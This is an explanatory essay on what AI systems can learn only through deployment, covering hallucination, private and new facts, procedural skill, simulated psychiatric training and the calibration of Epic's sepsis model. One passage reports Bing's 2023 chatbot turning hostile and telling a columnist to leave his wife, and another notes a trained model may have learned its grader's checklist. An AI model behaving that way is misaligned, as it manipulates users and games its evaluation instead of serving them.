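Models that know more don't necessarily guess less. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Artificial Analysis reports hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, although only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than Astra. The hallucination rate can also fall without a large gain in knowledge. On the older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly.

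A model can answer a question wrongly even when its weights store the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models and separated facts that a model had never stored from facts that it had stored but couldn't produce. The strongest models it covered, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, had stored 95% to 98% of the tested facts. Yet they failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when they answered directly, and 11% to 12% when they could reason first. Failures were more common for obscure facts and also depended on the direction of the question. For instance, a model may name a person's employer but fail to name that person when given the employer. More reasoning can recover some of this knowledge without deployment.

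### Private facts and new facts

Reasoning cannot recover a fact that was never in the training text. Some of these facts are recorded but not public, such as the laboratory's timetable, patients' notes and trade secrets. Others arose after the developer collected the text, and there are some that nobody knew until people used the system.

Facts that staff know but have never written down belong with the private facts. Brookings' *Why gen AI can't fully replace us (for now)* argues that experts' unwritten knowledge may matter more than what they write. In 102 randomised trials of policies to help people find work, measured features of the programmes and their settings explained about 30% of the variation in results. Brookings suggests that some of the remaining variation reflects what experienced practitioners know. But that remainder also includes measurement error and every feature the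 researchers didn't record, so its size doesn't show how much unwritten knowledge matters.

Retrieval from the hospital's documents works well in principle for private facts, and the developer never has to train on the records. The 2022 study of rare facts found that retrieval made models less dependent on how often a fact had appeared in pretraining. The hospital still needs permission to use the documents, and somebody must keep them accurate. If the timetable lists a six o'clock deadline for samples but the technicians stop accepting them at half past five, retrieval will supply the wrong time.

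New facts bring an extra difficulty because a model's training text may contain no sign that it is out of date. Suppose a regulator withdraws a drug in March and the training text ends the previous autumn. The text contains thousands of passages that recommend the drug and none that report the withdrawal, so a model that searches only when its confidence is low won't search. A hospital can avoid this by making its software check every prescription against a current list, whether or not the model runs a search. Someone has to foresee which facts are likely to change, but they can do that before the hospital uses the system to treat anyone.

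Developers can also train new facts into the weights, and wording matters there too. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared repeating one sentence with training on restatements, questions and implications of the same fact. With repetition, a model scored 26 to 28 points higher under lenient marking than under strict, while varied examples cut the gap to 3 or 4 points. A model can write the variations itself, so they may add little work. For a timetable that changes every few months, putting the current version in the prompt is simpler.

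Together, these methods can supply most private and new facts that somebody has written down and will share. An organisation may take a long time to agree to share them, but the delay comes from permissions and record-keeping. The system can learn a fact such as the laboratory's closing time without first making mistakes on real cases.

### Facts that come to light in use

In 2024, Waymo's driverless taxis began honking at one another at night in a San Francisco car park where they gathered between trips, keeping the neighbours awake. Waymo had programmed each car to sound its horn if another vehicle reversed towards it, which was sensible on a street, but the car park was full of Waymo's own cars manoeuvring into spaces. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, gives the episode as an example of what the company learned only from running the cars.

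Microsoft had a similar surprise in February 2023, when it gave the public early access to a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot mostly behaved well in short exchanges but could become hostile or emotional in long ones. In a conversation of about two hours, it told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that sessions of fifteen or more questions could confuse the model. It limited conversations to five turns, then gradually raised the limit.

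Use revealed both problems, but testing could have revealed them too. Waymo knew its horn rule and knew that its cars would share a car park. If it had simulated twenty of them parking at once, its engineers would probably have discovered the honking before the neighbours did. Microsoft could have paid people to talk to the chatbot for hours about its feelings. Neither company thought of the test it needed. A more capable AI system might suggest many such tests before release, leaving fewer problems for the public to discover, but there are too many possible situations to test them all.

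Developers can't discover some other facts through any test they run on a computer. Suppose a new drug has a serious side effect in one patient in 10,000, for reasons that nobody understands. A trial with 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of producing no cases. Once a million people have taken the drug, there will be about a hundred. A simulation wouldn't reveal the side effect unless it already included the biology that causes it. Second Thoughts quotes a broader version of this point from Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that some knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, from drug trials to economic policy, and that society won't allow those experiments to grow without limit.

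How people respond to a system can be just as hard to foresee. Nurses might start entering symptoms differently once they learn which words make an AI system order a scan, and no text can record that habit before the system arrives. People can learn facts like this only through deployment, and the same is true of rare effects that no existing theory or data would predict. These facts are far fewer than those a newcomer has to learn, but they can include effects that harm people.

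Each of these facts needs to be discovered only once. When Waymo changed its software, every car in the fleet could stop honking, including those that had never spent a night in that car park. If one hospital traces a patient's bleeding to a new combination of drugs, a developer can add a sentence about it to the prompt of every copy of its system that afternoon, at almost no cost. This can happen only if somebody at the hospital recognises the cause and is free to report it.

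## Procedural skill: whether practice can be learned from text

A developer can give every copy of an AI system a new fact in an afternoon by adding a sentence to the prompt, but no single sentence would teach a system to take a good history from a frightened patient. Medical students who have read textbook explanations of how to do it still do it badly at first. If the skill they lack can come only from working with real patients, an AI system will need to work with real patients too, however much it has read.

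### Knowing how and knowing that

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined a clever chess player who tells a weak one every rule and maxim he can think of. The weak player memorises them all but still plays badly, because he lacks something they don't contain.

Ryle also argued more generally that acting intelligently can't always depend on first considering a fact about how to act. People can consider facts well or badly. A player may, for example, think of a maxim that doesn't fit the position. If acting intelligently always required considering a fact first, he would need to consider another fact about which maxims to consider, and so on without end. Ryle concludes, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, that it would be "a logical impossibility for anyone ever to break into the circle". People do act intelligently,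 so some of the intelligence must lie in the action itself. For Ryle, knowing how is an ability, made up of dispositions to act well in many different circumstances.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson reply in *Knowing How* (2001) that people can use a fact without thinking about it. Someone who opens a door uses her knowledge that turning the handle will open it, but she doesn't stop to consider this, so the regress never starts. In their view, knowing how to swim means knowing that a particular way of swimming is one you could use yourself.

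If knowing how to swim is just knowing that a certain way of swimming is one you could use, it seems too easy to acquire. A swimming instructor can point to a swimmer and truthfully tell a beginner, "You could swim like that", and the beginner can believe him and still be unable to swim. Stanley and Williamson answer that the beginner knows the right fact but doesn't grasp it in a practical way. Critics doubt that this answer differs much from Ryle's view, because grasping a way of swimming practically sounds a lot like being able to swim.

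Stanley later suggested that automatic mechanisms apply the relevant facts, which would also stop the regress. *Problems with Intellectualism* objects that this can't adequately explain skilled action. In *Skill*, Stanley and Williamson (2017) treat skill as a disposition to gain the knowledge that guides an action. A baseball fielder, for example, knows where the ball will land because of his skill at fielding. So even Stanley and Williamson, who think that knowing how is a form of knowing facts, don't treat skill as a fixed stock of facts.

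The two sides therefore make similar predictions about a system trained on text. Both allow for a model that recites every maxim and plays badly. Neither rules out learning the skill from text, because a language model has to predict the text, whereas Ryle's weak player stores the maxims as facts. If the text includes thousands of chess games, the model practices guessing which moves good players chose. Ryle would judge the result by how well the model plays. Stanley and Williamson could use the same evidence to decide whether it has a practical grasp of the game.

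### From stated rules to fast routines

The psychologist John Anderson proposed a theory of how people turn facts into skill. A learner starts by working through stated rules one at a time. With practice, she merges steps that regularly follow one another and builds the facts she needs into the steps, so she no longer has to recall those facts. She then has routines that suitable situations trigger. Anderson called this change compilation. Further practice strengthens the routines that work and restricts those triggered in the wrong situations.

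A trainee putting in her first chest drain recalls that she should insert it just above a rib, because blood vessels and a nerve run along the lower edge of each rib. She finds the rib and checks it twice. After fifty drains, she picks the right place without recalling the rule, and she may have to stop and think when a student asks her why.

If models learn in a similar way, a model that has only read instructions should be slow and unreliable at following them. It should do better when it writes out each step than when it answers immediately, and practice should narrow the difference. The routines Anderson describes are also specific to their use, so practice at one task might help little with another that relies on the same facts.

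### What models learn from written procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced models' answers back to training documents. They asked each of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as calculating a slope. For each of five million pretraining documents, they estimated how much the probability of the model's answer would change if the document had counted slightly more in training.

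For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions put to the smaller model and 30% of those put to the larger one. For mathematical questions, it almost never appeared there, even when it was somewhere else in the five million documents, which suggests that the models weren't looking up stored answers. Many of the documents that influenced the mathematical answers showed a method instead, in formulas or in code. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers, while the factual questions relied on mostly separate documents.

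Ruis and colleagues chose school-level mathematics problems of kinds that the models already solved at least 80% of the time, so their results don't show how far this sort of learning extends. The results do count against the idea that models get only facts from text. A worked solution is a record of somebody carrying out a procedure, and a model that learns to predict it gets practice at producing the steps.

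Models can also gain skill from data that contain no facts about the world. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on strings of balanced brackets, then on looking up one item among 30 labelled pairs. Accuracy reached 98%, compared with 10% for models that hadn't seen the brackets. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to look back for the one that opened it, and it probably reused this ability to find the right label. The benefit disappeared when Jiang and colleagues shuffled the training data, which kept the symbols but destroyed their structure. They also tried data of this kind on larger models, with up to 1.3 billion weights. After a small amount of this training, a model needed only 55% of the usual amount of web text to predict web text equally well.

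Neither study tested whether a model can carry out a procedure after training only on a description of it. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Programming by Backprop*, using short computer programs built from random arithmetic so that they could not have been in any model's earlier training data. They first trained a model on the code of 100 programs with worked examples of what each one does, then on the code alone of another 100. To test the model, they gave it the name of a program from the second group and an input, and asked for the output without showing the code again.

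Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, got 37% of these questions right. It had scored zero before the training, and either stage alone gave it little or no ability. A model that had only read the code was thus like Ryle's weak player. After practising on other programs, though, it could partly carry out procedures it had never seen performed. It seems to have practised the general skill of turning instructions into actions. This is more transfer than one would expect if all compiled skill were specific to one procedure.

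After the first stage, reading a program's code helped the models as much as seeing up to 100 worked examples. They still did better when they could see the code than when they relied on memory, and better when they wrote out the steps than when they answered immediately, as Anderson's theory would suggest. Descriptions in plain English worked less well than code, although the difference was smaller for larger models. This limits what the result implies for expert work, because a program specifies every step, whereas a clinical guideline is written in English and assumes that the reader knows what a very sick patient looks like.

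Another experiment by Cook and colleagues suggests how descriptions and practice complement each other. They trained GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, on new ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet. Models trained on examples did worse when most of the examples used a few common shifts and the test used others. Training on the cipher's program code made performance steadier across shifts, and training on both gave the best results. A textbook could similarly help a trainee who sees mainly common cases, because the general rule also covers the rare ones.

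### Stating the right action and taking another

A model can work out the right thing to do and then do something else. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports this in Google's Gemma2 models playing a simple game. The player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible from a row of buttons, each with a different average payout. Pressing only the best button found so far is a mistake early on, because a better one may still be untried.

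A well-known algorithm handles this by giving each button a score equal to its average payout so far plus a bonus, which is larger for buttons the player has pressed less often. The player presses the button with the highest score. Schmied and colleagues asked the largest Gemma2 model, with 27 billion weights, to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button 87% of the time. But even after reasoning correctly, it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time and the right button 21% of the time.

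The model fell short mostly because it explored too little. With ten buttons and no instructions to use the algorithm, it tried only six or seven of them in 50 presses. When Schmied and colleagues made it try every button once at the start, it played almost as well as possible.

They then used reinforcement learning to train the two smaller models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, which wrote out their reasoning before each choice. Both models lost less reward through bad choices, and the smallest one tried more of the buttons, although it still explored too little. An extra reward for pressing untried buttons raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. The same method raised the smallest model's average score at noughts and crosses against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, on a scale from −1 to 1. The model also learned to draw against a strong program that had beaten it almost every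 time.

Schmied and colleagues also found a remedy in this game that didn't require practice. They trained a model to imitate written records of 32,000 games played by the algorithm, and it then performed about as well as the algorithm. The model learned from text when to explore, because the text recorded what a good player did at each step instead of describing how to play. Few professions keep records like that. Hospital notes usually give the treatment and a brief reason for it, but not the questions the doctor considered and decided not to ask.

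These are small models from 2024, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to current systems. But the experiment still shows that a model can explain the right choice without making it. The 27-billion-weight model would have scored well on an exam that tested only its explanations, and a hospital that relied on that score would have been badly misled about how the model acts.

### Can text teach expert procedures?

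Chen and Qu (2026) go much further in *InvestPhilBench*, arguing that text is a declarative medium and that models trained on it can't reliably acquire expert procedures. On their reading of Anderson, compilation requires applying the rules, "which text-only training cannot provide".

Chen and Qu's test covers the methods of nine famous investors. The first step in Warren Buffett's checklist, for example, is to decide whether a business falls within what he understands. They report that he has said drug companies don't. A model that applies his method to a drug company should therefore reject it at the first step. If it goes on to discuss the share price, it has not followed the procedure, even if everything it says about the price is true.

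The evidence for their conclusion is weak. In an early pilot, older models scored 16 percentage points lower on questions that asked for a whole procedure than on questions about what a principle means. But Chen and Qu report that all four newer models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, scored slightly higher on the procedures.

Chen and Qu also use a stricter measure, based on whether a model names each step, gives the right verdict and mentions the required details. Three of the four models scored about 0.77 out of 1 when they reconstructed a procedure and around 0.6 when they applied one to a new case. But human judges haven't yet checked this measure, and no human expert has taken the test. Chen and Qu estimate an expert's result only for their main score, so nobody knows whether 0.77 on the stricter measure is better or worse than an expert would do.

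The models also answered from memory, so a model that leaves out one of Buffett's conditions may just lack declarative knowledge, which a memo could supply. Chen and Qu tried something close to this by giving two cheaper models the principles most relevant to each question. Scores on the procedural questions rose from 0.59 to 0.89 for one model and from 0.77 to 0.84 for the other. There were only four such questions, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that missing facts explain at least part of the shortfall.

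The test also doesn't isolate text-only training, because developers almost certainly gave these models reinforcement learning after pretraining. Poor scores therefore can't show what text alone fails to teach. The premise is doubtful too, because text contains worked solutions, annotated games and transcripts as well as descriptions. Cook and colleagues' results support the narrower claim that descriptions teach a model little unless it has also practised following descriptions, and this practice can take place in text.

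### When practice produces skilled intuition

Even for people, practice teaches some skills and not others. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman mainly studied errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied how firefighters and nurses make good decisions under pressure. In 2009 they published a joint paper examining their differences, in which they mostly agreed and named two conditions for skilled intuition. The surroundings must be regular enough that signs a person can notice reliably predict what happens next. The person must also have a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

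Kahneman later compared anaesthetists, who usually see the effect of a decision within minutes, with radiologists, who may never find out about a tumour they missed and then cannot learn from the mistake. People who pick shares get feedback from prices every day, but prices depend on too many other things to show whether a choice was good. On this view, Chen and Qu's subject is an awkward place to look for expert skill.

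Researchers disagree about what an expert gains from good practice. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, defend Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's account, in which learners gradually stop following rules. A new nurse works through a checklist, while an experienced one notices a change in a patient's breathing or colour, often before the monitors register it, and responds without deliberating. The psychologist Fernand Gobet objects that this account underrates analysis, and argues that experts use stored patterns to guide a search through possible actions. AlphaZero's play fits Gobet's description better than the Dreyfuses', since it used a network to identify promising moves and a search to examine them. On either account, the learner needs many varied cases.

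A simulator can supply those cases and score each one as soon as it ends. AlphaZero had ideal practice because its simulator was chess itself. Simulated patients also behave in regular ways, but their designers built those regularities in, so a system could become very good at interviewing them and still misread real people. Cases practiced in simulation therefore have to behave like real ones. Kahneman and Klein could take this for granted because the experts they studied learned on the job.

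### Practice on simulated psychiatric patients

Psychiatry is a demanding test of simulated practice because much of the diagnosis depends on the conversation. A doctor may lose the patient's trust by asking too bluntly, or never reach a diagnosis by only sympathising. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, tried to teach this skill to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, without using real patients.

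A language model wrote 48,243 cases, each with a diagnosis, a medical history, a personality and facts that the patient would reveal only if asked in the right way. A second model played the patient. After every message, it updated the patient's hidden mood and how openly the patient was speaking. When the conversation ended, the trainee submitted its possible diagnoses and a treatment plan. The first model graded everything against a clinical checklist, with heavy penalties for missing a danger to the patient. The grades were the rewards in reinforcement learning.

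For the main test, psychiatrists took over the role of the patients. In each of 60 scenarios, a psychiatrist talked by text with both the trained model and the original one, without being told which was which. Other psychiatrists then rated the transcripts and preferred the trained model in 46 of the 60 pairs.

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical skills, from 1 to 5 | 2.32 | 3.04 |
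| Appropriate set of possible diagnoses | 33% | 68% |
| Comprehensive and appropriate treatment | 27% | 47% |
| Typical number of messages from the model | 8 | 60 |

This comes close to a memo test. Both models had the same detailed instructions on taking a history, building rapport and checking for danger, and the training used no extra medical texts. The original model still stopped after eight messages, while the trained model kept asking questions. Its largest gains were in basic history-taking, such as asking about past illnesses and current medicines. Length alone doesn't seem to explain the better ratings, since the scenarios with the most extra messages weren't clearly the ones with the largest gains.

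The separation isn't perfect. The trained model may have learned from its grades which topics the checklist covered, and someone could have put those topics in a longer memo. Schmidgall and colleagues didn't compare it with a model trained on the checklist without any conversations, which would have shown how much the practice itself contributed. Treatment improved less than diagnosis, and the researchers suspect the small model didn't know enough about treatments. If so, practice taught it to find out more about the patient but couldn't supply the pharmacology it lacked.

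Training in the simulator improved the model, but testing in it gave a poor estimate of how much and in which scenarios. Schmidgall and colleagues divided the trained model's average gain by how much the gain varied between scenarios. The result was 2.11 with simulated patients and an automatic grader, but 0.71 with psychiatrists as both patients and graders. Interviews with simulated patients were also much shorter, typically 16 messages instead of 60. Simulated patients may have revealed hidden information more easily, although the software differed too. Gains in simulation barely predicted which scenarios would show the largest gains with psychiatrists (the correlation was 0.09).

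Serious failures remained after training. Schmidgall and colleagues wrote 256 simulated cases to provoke dangerous mistakes, often by having the patient hide a crisis behind a minor complaint. The original model failed to send patients in immediate danger to urgent care in 30.5% of these cases, and the trained model in 12.9%. The trained model still missed at least one critical question in 61% of ordinary simulated interviews.

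By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, the model had plenty of practice and prompt feedback. But the feedback came from a script and a grader, not from patients' outcomes. The model that graded the interviews had also written the diagnoses and treatment recommendations for the training cases, and no clinician reviewed these individually. If that model was wrong about how suicidal people talk, its grades would have reflected the error, and the practice would have reinforced it. Psychiatrists playing patients might expose some such errors, but Schmidgall and colleagues warn that they may act out symptoms in an overly textbook way. The study included no real patients and didn't compare the model with human clinicians, so it doesn't show how much of the skill would carry over to a clinic.

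### Skills that need live cases

The best models of late 2026 can finish a week's worth of software work, but they still fall short at the varied jobs that Epoch AI's staff do and at designing AI tests for METR. This is roughly the pattern one would expect from Kahneman and Klein's conditions. A computer can check within seconds whether a program works, so developers can give a model millions of rounds of practice. It may take a year to find out whether a research plan was good, and even then people may disagree. However, missing facts, rather than a lack of practice, may explain some of the failures at Epoch. Cotra suggested to Narayanan that skills learned on code may also carry over to messier work as models improve.

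A faithful simulator lets a system practise tasks whose real outcomes are slow. A spacecraft may take seven years to reach Saturn, but engineers understand gravity well enough to simulate the journey in minutes, so a system could practise steering through thousands of simulated journeys in a day. Quick outcomes help even without a simulator, because existing records usually include them. Modern anaesthetic equipment can log each dose and the patient's blood pressure a minute later, so a developer could train a model on old logs without involving a new patient. But the logs would cover only the doses anaesthetists chose to give, so the model would learn little about others.

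The skills that most need live cases have neither a faithful simulator nor quick, visible outcomes. One example is choosing a treatment for someone with depression, chronic pain and a history of stopping medication. The psychiatrist may wait months to see whether the treatment works. If the patient improves, the reason may be a new job, and if the patient stops coming, the psychiatrist may never find out why. A developer can't simulate this faithfully without already knowing how such patients respond, which is what the practice was supposed to teach. Guiding a junior colleague through a bad year and judging which of two research programmes deserves ten years of funding are probably also examples.

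Using a system on live cases isn't enough to teach it these skills. A radiologist who never hears about the tumours she missed can read scans for thirty years without getting better at finding them. This may be one reason why doctors with more years in practice don't generally give better care. Likewise, a model could read a million scans without anyone learning what it missed. Somebody has to find out what happened to the patients and match the outcomes to the original decisions. The developer then has to train a new version on the results, because the released model's weights won't change by themselves. Any hospitals that have already matched outcomes to decisions for their doctors will have some of the cases a model needs.

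## Local calibration: fitting judgements to the cases at one site

Hospitals can also use records that match decisions with outcomes to calibrate a model locally, which usually takes far fewer records than teaching it a skill. Learning a skill may require changing millions of the model's weights, but if the model already ranks the hospital's patients well by risk, correcting its risk estimates may require adjusting only one or two numbers.

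### Ranking patients and getting the risks right

Researchers usually measure discrimination with the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every risk the model gives would not change it.

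A model can also be perfectly calibrated without discriminating at all. If 2% of a department's patients have had a heart attack, a system that gives everyone a 2% risk is right on average, but it doesn't help doctors tell which patients have had one.

Poor calibration can change who gets treated even when a model ranks patients well by risk. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a comparison of two models for predicting cardiovascular disease on data from two million people in the UK. The models ranked people almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776, but the one with the higher AUC overestimated the risks. If doctors treated every man aged 35 to 74 whose predicted risk was above 20%, they would treat 206 men in every 1,000 using the model that overestimated risk and 110 using the other.

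A model can be well calibrated overall but miscalibrated at every hospital that uses it. Suppose patients with the same symptoms have a 10% risk of a disease at one hospital and a 2% risk at another, and the hospitals see equal numbers of them. A model that gives all these patients a 6% risk is right on average but wrong at each hospital. Language models have a further problem, because pretraining calibrates them to text, which isn't a random sample of patients. Doctors tend to publish case reports about unusual illnesses, so a model that predicted case reports perfectly would overestimate how common rare diseases are among ordinary patients.

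### Correcting for a different base rate

If two sites differ only in their base rates, a short formula corrects every risk. It uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. A 50% risk has odds of 1, and a 10% risk has odds of 1/9. By Bayes' rule,

patient's odds = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio shows how many times more common the patient's findings are among people with the condition than among people without it. Suppose that people with the condition look the same at both sites, and so do people without it. The likelihood ratio is then the same too, and dividing the equation for the new site by the equation for the old one gives

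new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

A hospital where 2% of patients have a condition might use a model from a hospital where 10% do. The base-rate odds are 1/9 at the original hospital and 1/49 at the new one, so the model's odds need to be multiplied by 9/49, or about 0.184. A predicted risk of 50%, which is odds of 1, then becomes odds of 0.184, or a risk of 15.5%.

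Counting patients gives the same answer. Suppose a test is positive in 45% of people with the condition and 5% of people without it.

| Per 1,000 patients | Old site | New site |
|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Have it and test positive | 45 | 9 |
| Don't have it but test positive | 45 | 49 |
| Risk after a positive test | 45 of 90, or 50% | 9 of 58, or 15.5% |

The base rate is a fifth of what it was, but the patient's risk has fallen by only about two thirds. A patient with a 99% risk at the old site would still have a 95% risk at the new one, because such strong evidence outweighs the change in base rate. Halving the risks worked in the earlier chest-pain example only because patients without heart attacks looked slightly riskier at the new hospital than at the old one.

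In practice, sites usually differ in other ways too. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing blocked coronary arteries, developed on patients at 18 European and American centres. Of those patients, 31% had the disease, compared with 44% in Innsbruck, so the formula would have raised every risk estimate there. But the model already overestimated risk in Innsbruck, giving odds that were on average nearly three times what they should have been. The formula would have raised them to about five times the correct value.

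### Recalibrating with local outcomes

A hospital that has recorded outcomes doesn't have to assume that only the base rate differs. It can estimate the correction directly, using

ln(new odds) = a + b × ln(old odds)

The intercept, a, shifts all the risks up or down. The base-rate formula is the special case in which b is 1 and a is the logarithm of the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old, or −1.69 for the change from 10% to 2%. The slope, b, spreads the risks out or pulls them together. It should be below 1 if a model's high risks are too high and its low risks too low, often because its developers fitted it too closely to chance patterns in their data. In Innsbruck, the slope was 0.63. With a at 0, that slope would turn a 90% risk into 80% and a 10% risk into 20%.

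Neither number changes the order of the patients as long as the slope is positive, so recalibration can't improve a poor ranking. Improving the ranking requires re-estimating the model itself, as researchers did with the Innsbruck data.

Fitting an intercept takes a computer less than a second, but collecting the outcomes can take years. If a clinic sees 50 patients a week and 2% of them have the condition, it will need 100 weeks and 5,000 patients to record 100 cases. That would give only a rough estimate of the base rate, since an observed rate of 2% would be compatible with a true rate from about 1.6% to 2.4%. For a precise curve comparing predicted with observed risks across the whole range, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without. The clinic would need almost four years to record 200 cases.

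Old records can remove this wait, but only if they include outcomes and the clinic's patients haven't changed much since. Some outcomes also take a long time to observe. If a model predicts five-year survival, even a hospital with a million patients must wait five years to check this year's predictions.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, Narayanan and Kapoor's medical example, did well in the company's tests and badly elsewhere. Most of the trouble seems to have had causes other than a failure of local calibration, though such a failure could produce the same pattern.

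Epic built the first version of its sepsis prediction model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updated it several times an hour from the electronic record. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

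Researchers at the University of Michigan then examined its scores for 38,455 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The tool's AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, it flagged 6,971 stays, nearly one in five, and still missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. The tool identified just 183 of the patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics promptly.

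A different base rate alone couldn't have caused this, because it would have left the AUC unchanged. But Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed about which patients had sepsis. One of the researchers says in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis, which used only billing codes, was imprecise.

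Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found a more basic fault. One of the tool's inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Kamran and colleagues measured the effect in 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital by changing which scores they counted.

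| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All scores until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before doctors ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% |

An alert is most useful before doctors suspect sepsis, but at that stage Epic's tool did no better than chance. When Kamran and colleagues counted every score, including later ones, the tool did at least as well in Michigan as in Epic's own tests. Something unusual about Michigan's patients therefore seems unlikely to have caused the poor results.

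The antibiotics don't explain all of the Epic tool's fall in AUC, because hospitals also know less about a patient early in the stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they counted only its scores from before doctors acted. The Epic tool's larger fall suggests that it depended more on what doctors had already done.

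There were real differences between hospitals too. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists results for the same version at nine other hospitals, where its AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was lowest, at 0.54 and 0.56, in the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the tool also did worse where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. Sepsis is probably harder to pick out among patients who are already very ill. Recalibration couldn't have fixed this either, because the tool was ranking these patients badly.

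The episode is therefore weaker evidence for slow learning through use than it first appears. Epic could have found the problem with antibiotics before release by checking in old records whether scores rose before or after doctors ordered treatment. It would have needed records from more hospitals to find the differences between them, but nobody would have had to act on an alert.

### Versions trained on local patients

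Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each health system can train on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in 227,091 encounters at four American health systems that had all trained it this way. To compare the systems, the researchers found the cutoff score at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

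| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. Its AUCs ranged from 0.80 to 0.90 even when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But 74% to 87% of the encounters it flagged were false alarms, depending on the site. The results leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model isn't reliable for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

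It's hard to tell how much local training helped. Epic changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis at the same time, and Wong and colleagues had no copy of the new model without local training for comparison. Comparing results across studies would be misleading, because even the old version did better in this one, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. This study used a different definition of sepsis and included emergency patients who went home, many of whom were probably easy to recognise as low-risk.

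The scores in the table range from 14 to 37, so a hospital shouldn't copy another's alert threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. But the range doesn't prove that the model was badly calibrated. Where sepsis is easier to recognise, a well-calibrated model gives septic patients higher risk estimates, so a higher threshold can catch the same share of them.

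*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about calibration. Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in and around Boston, trained the second version of the model on about 250,000 of its own encounters. It then tested the model in shadow running, where a system produces decisions on live cases and staff record and compare them but don't act on them. Over almost 200,000 encounters, the model's AUC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis used in training.

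Even so, a score of 60 didn't mean a 60% risk. When Dutta and colleagues treated the scores as probabilities, the scores differed from the observed rates by about 5 percentage points on average, a large error when only 2.9% of patients had sepsis. Training on a quarter of a million local encounters had produced a good ranking but not usable probabilities, which the hospitals could probably get by recalibrating the scores on the same records.

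Calibrating a sepsis model would first require choosing a definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues compared three definitions on the same patients and found that the share with sepsis was 1.2%, 2.0% or 2.9%, depending on the definition. Probabilities that fit one definition would be wrong for the others, so a model has to fit how a hospital counts cases as well as its patients.

### An aortic model at a second hospital

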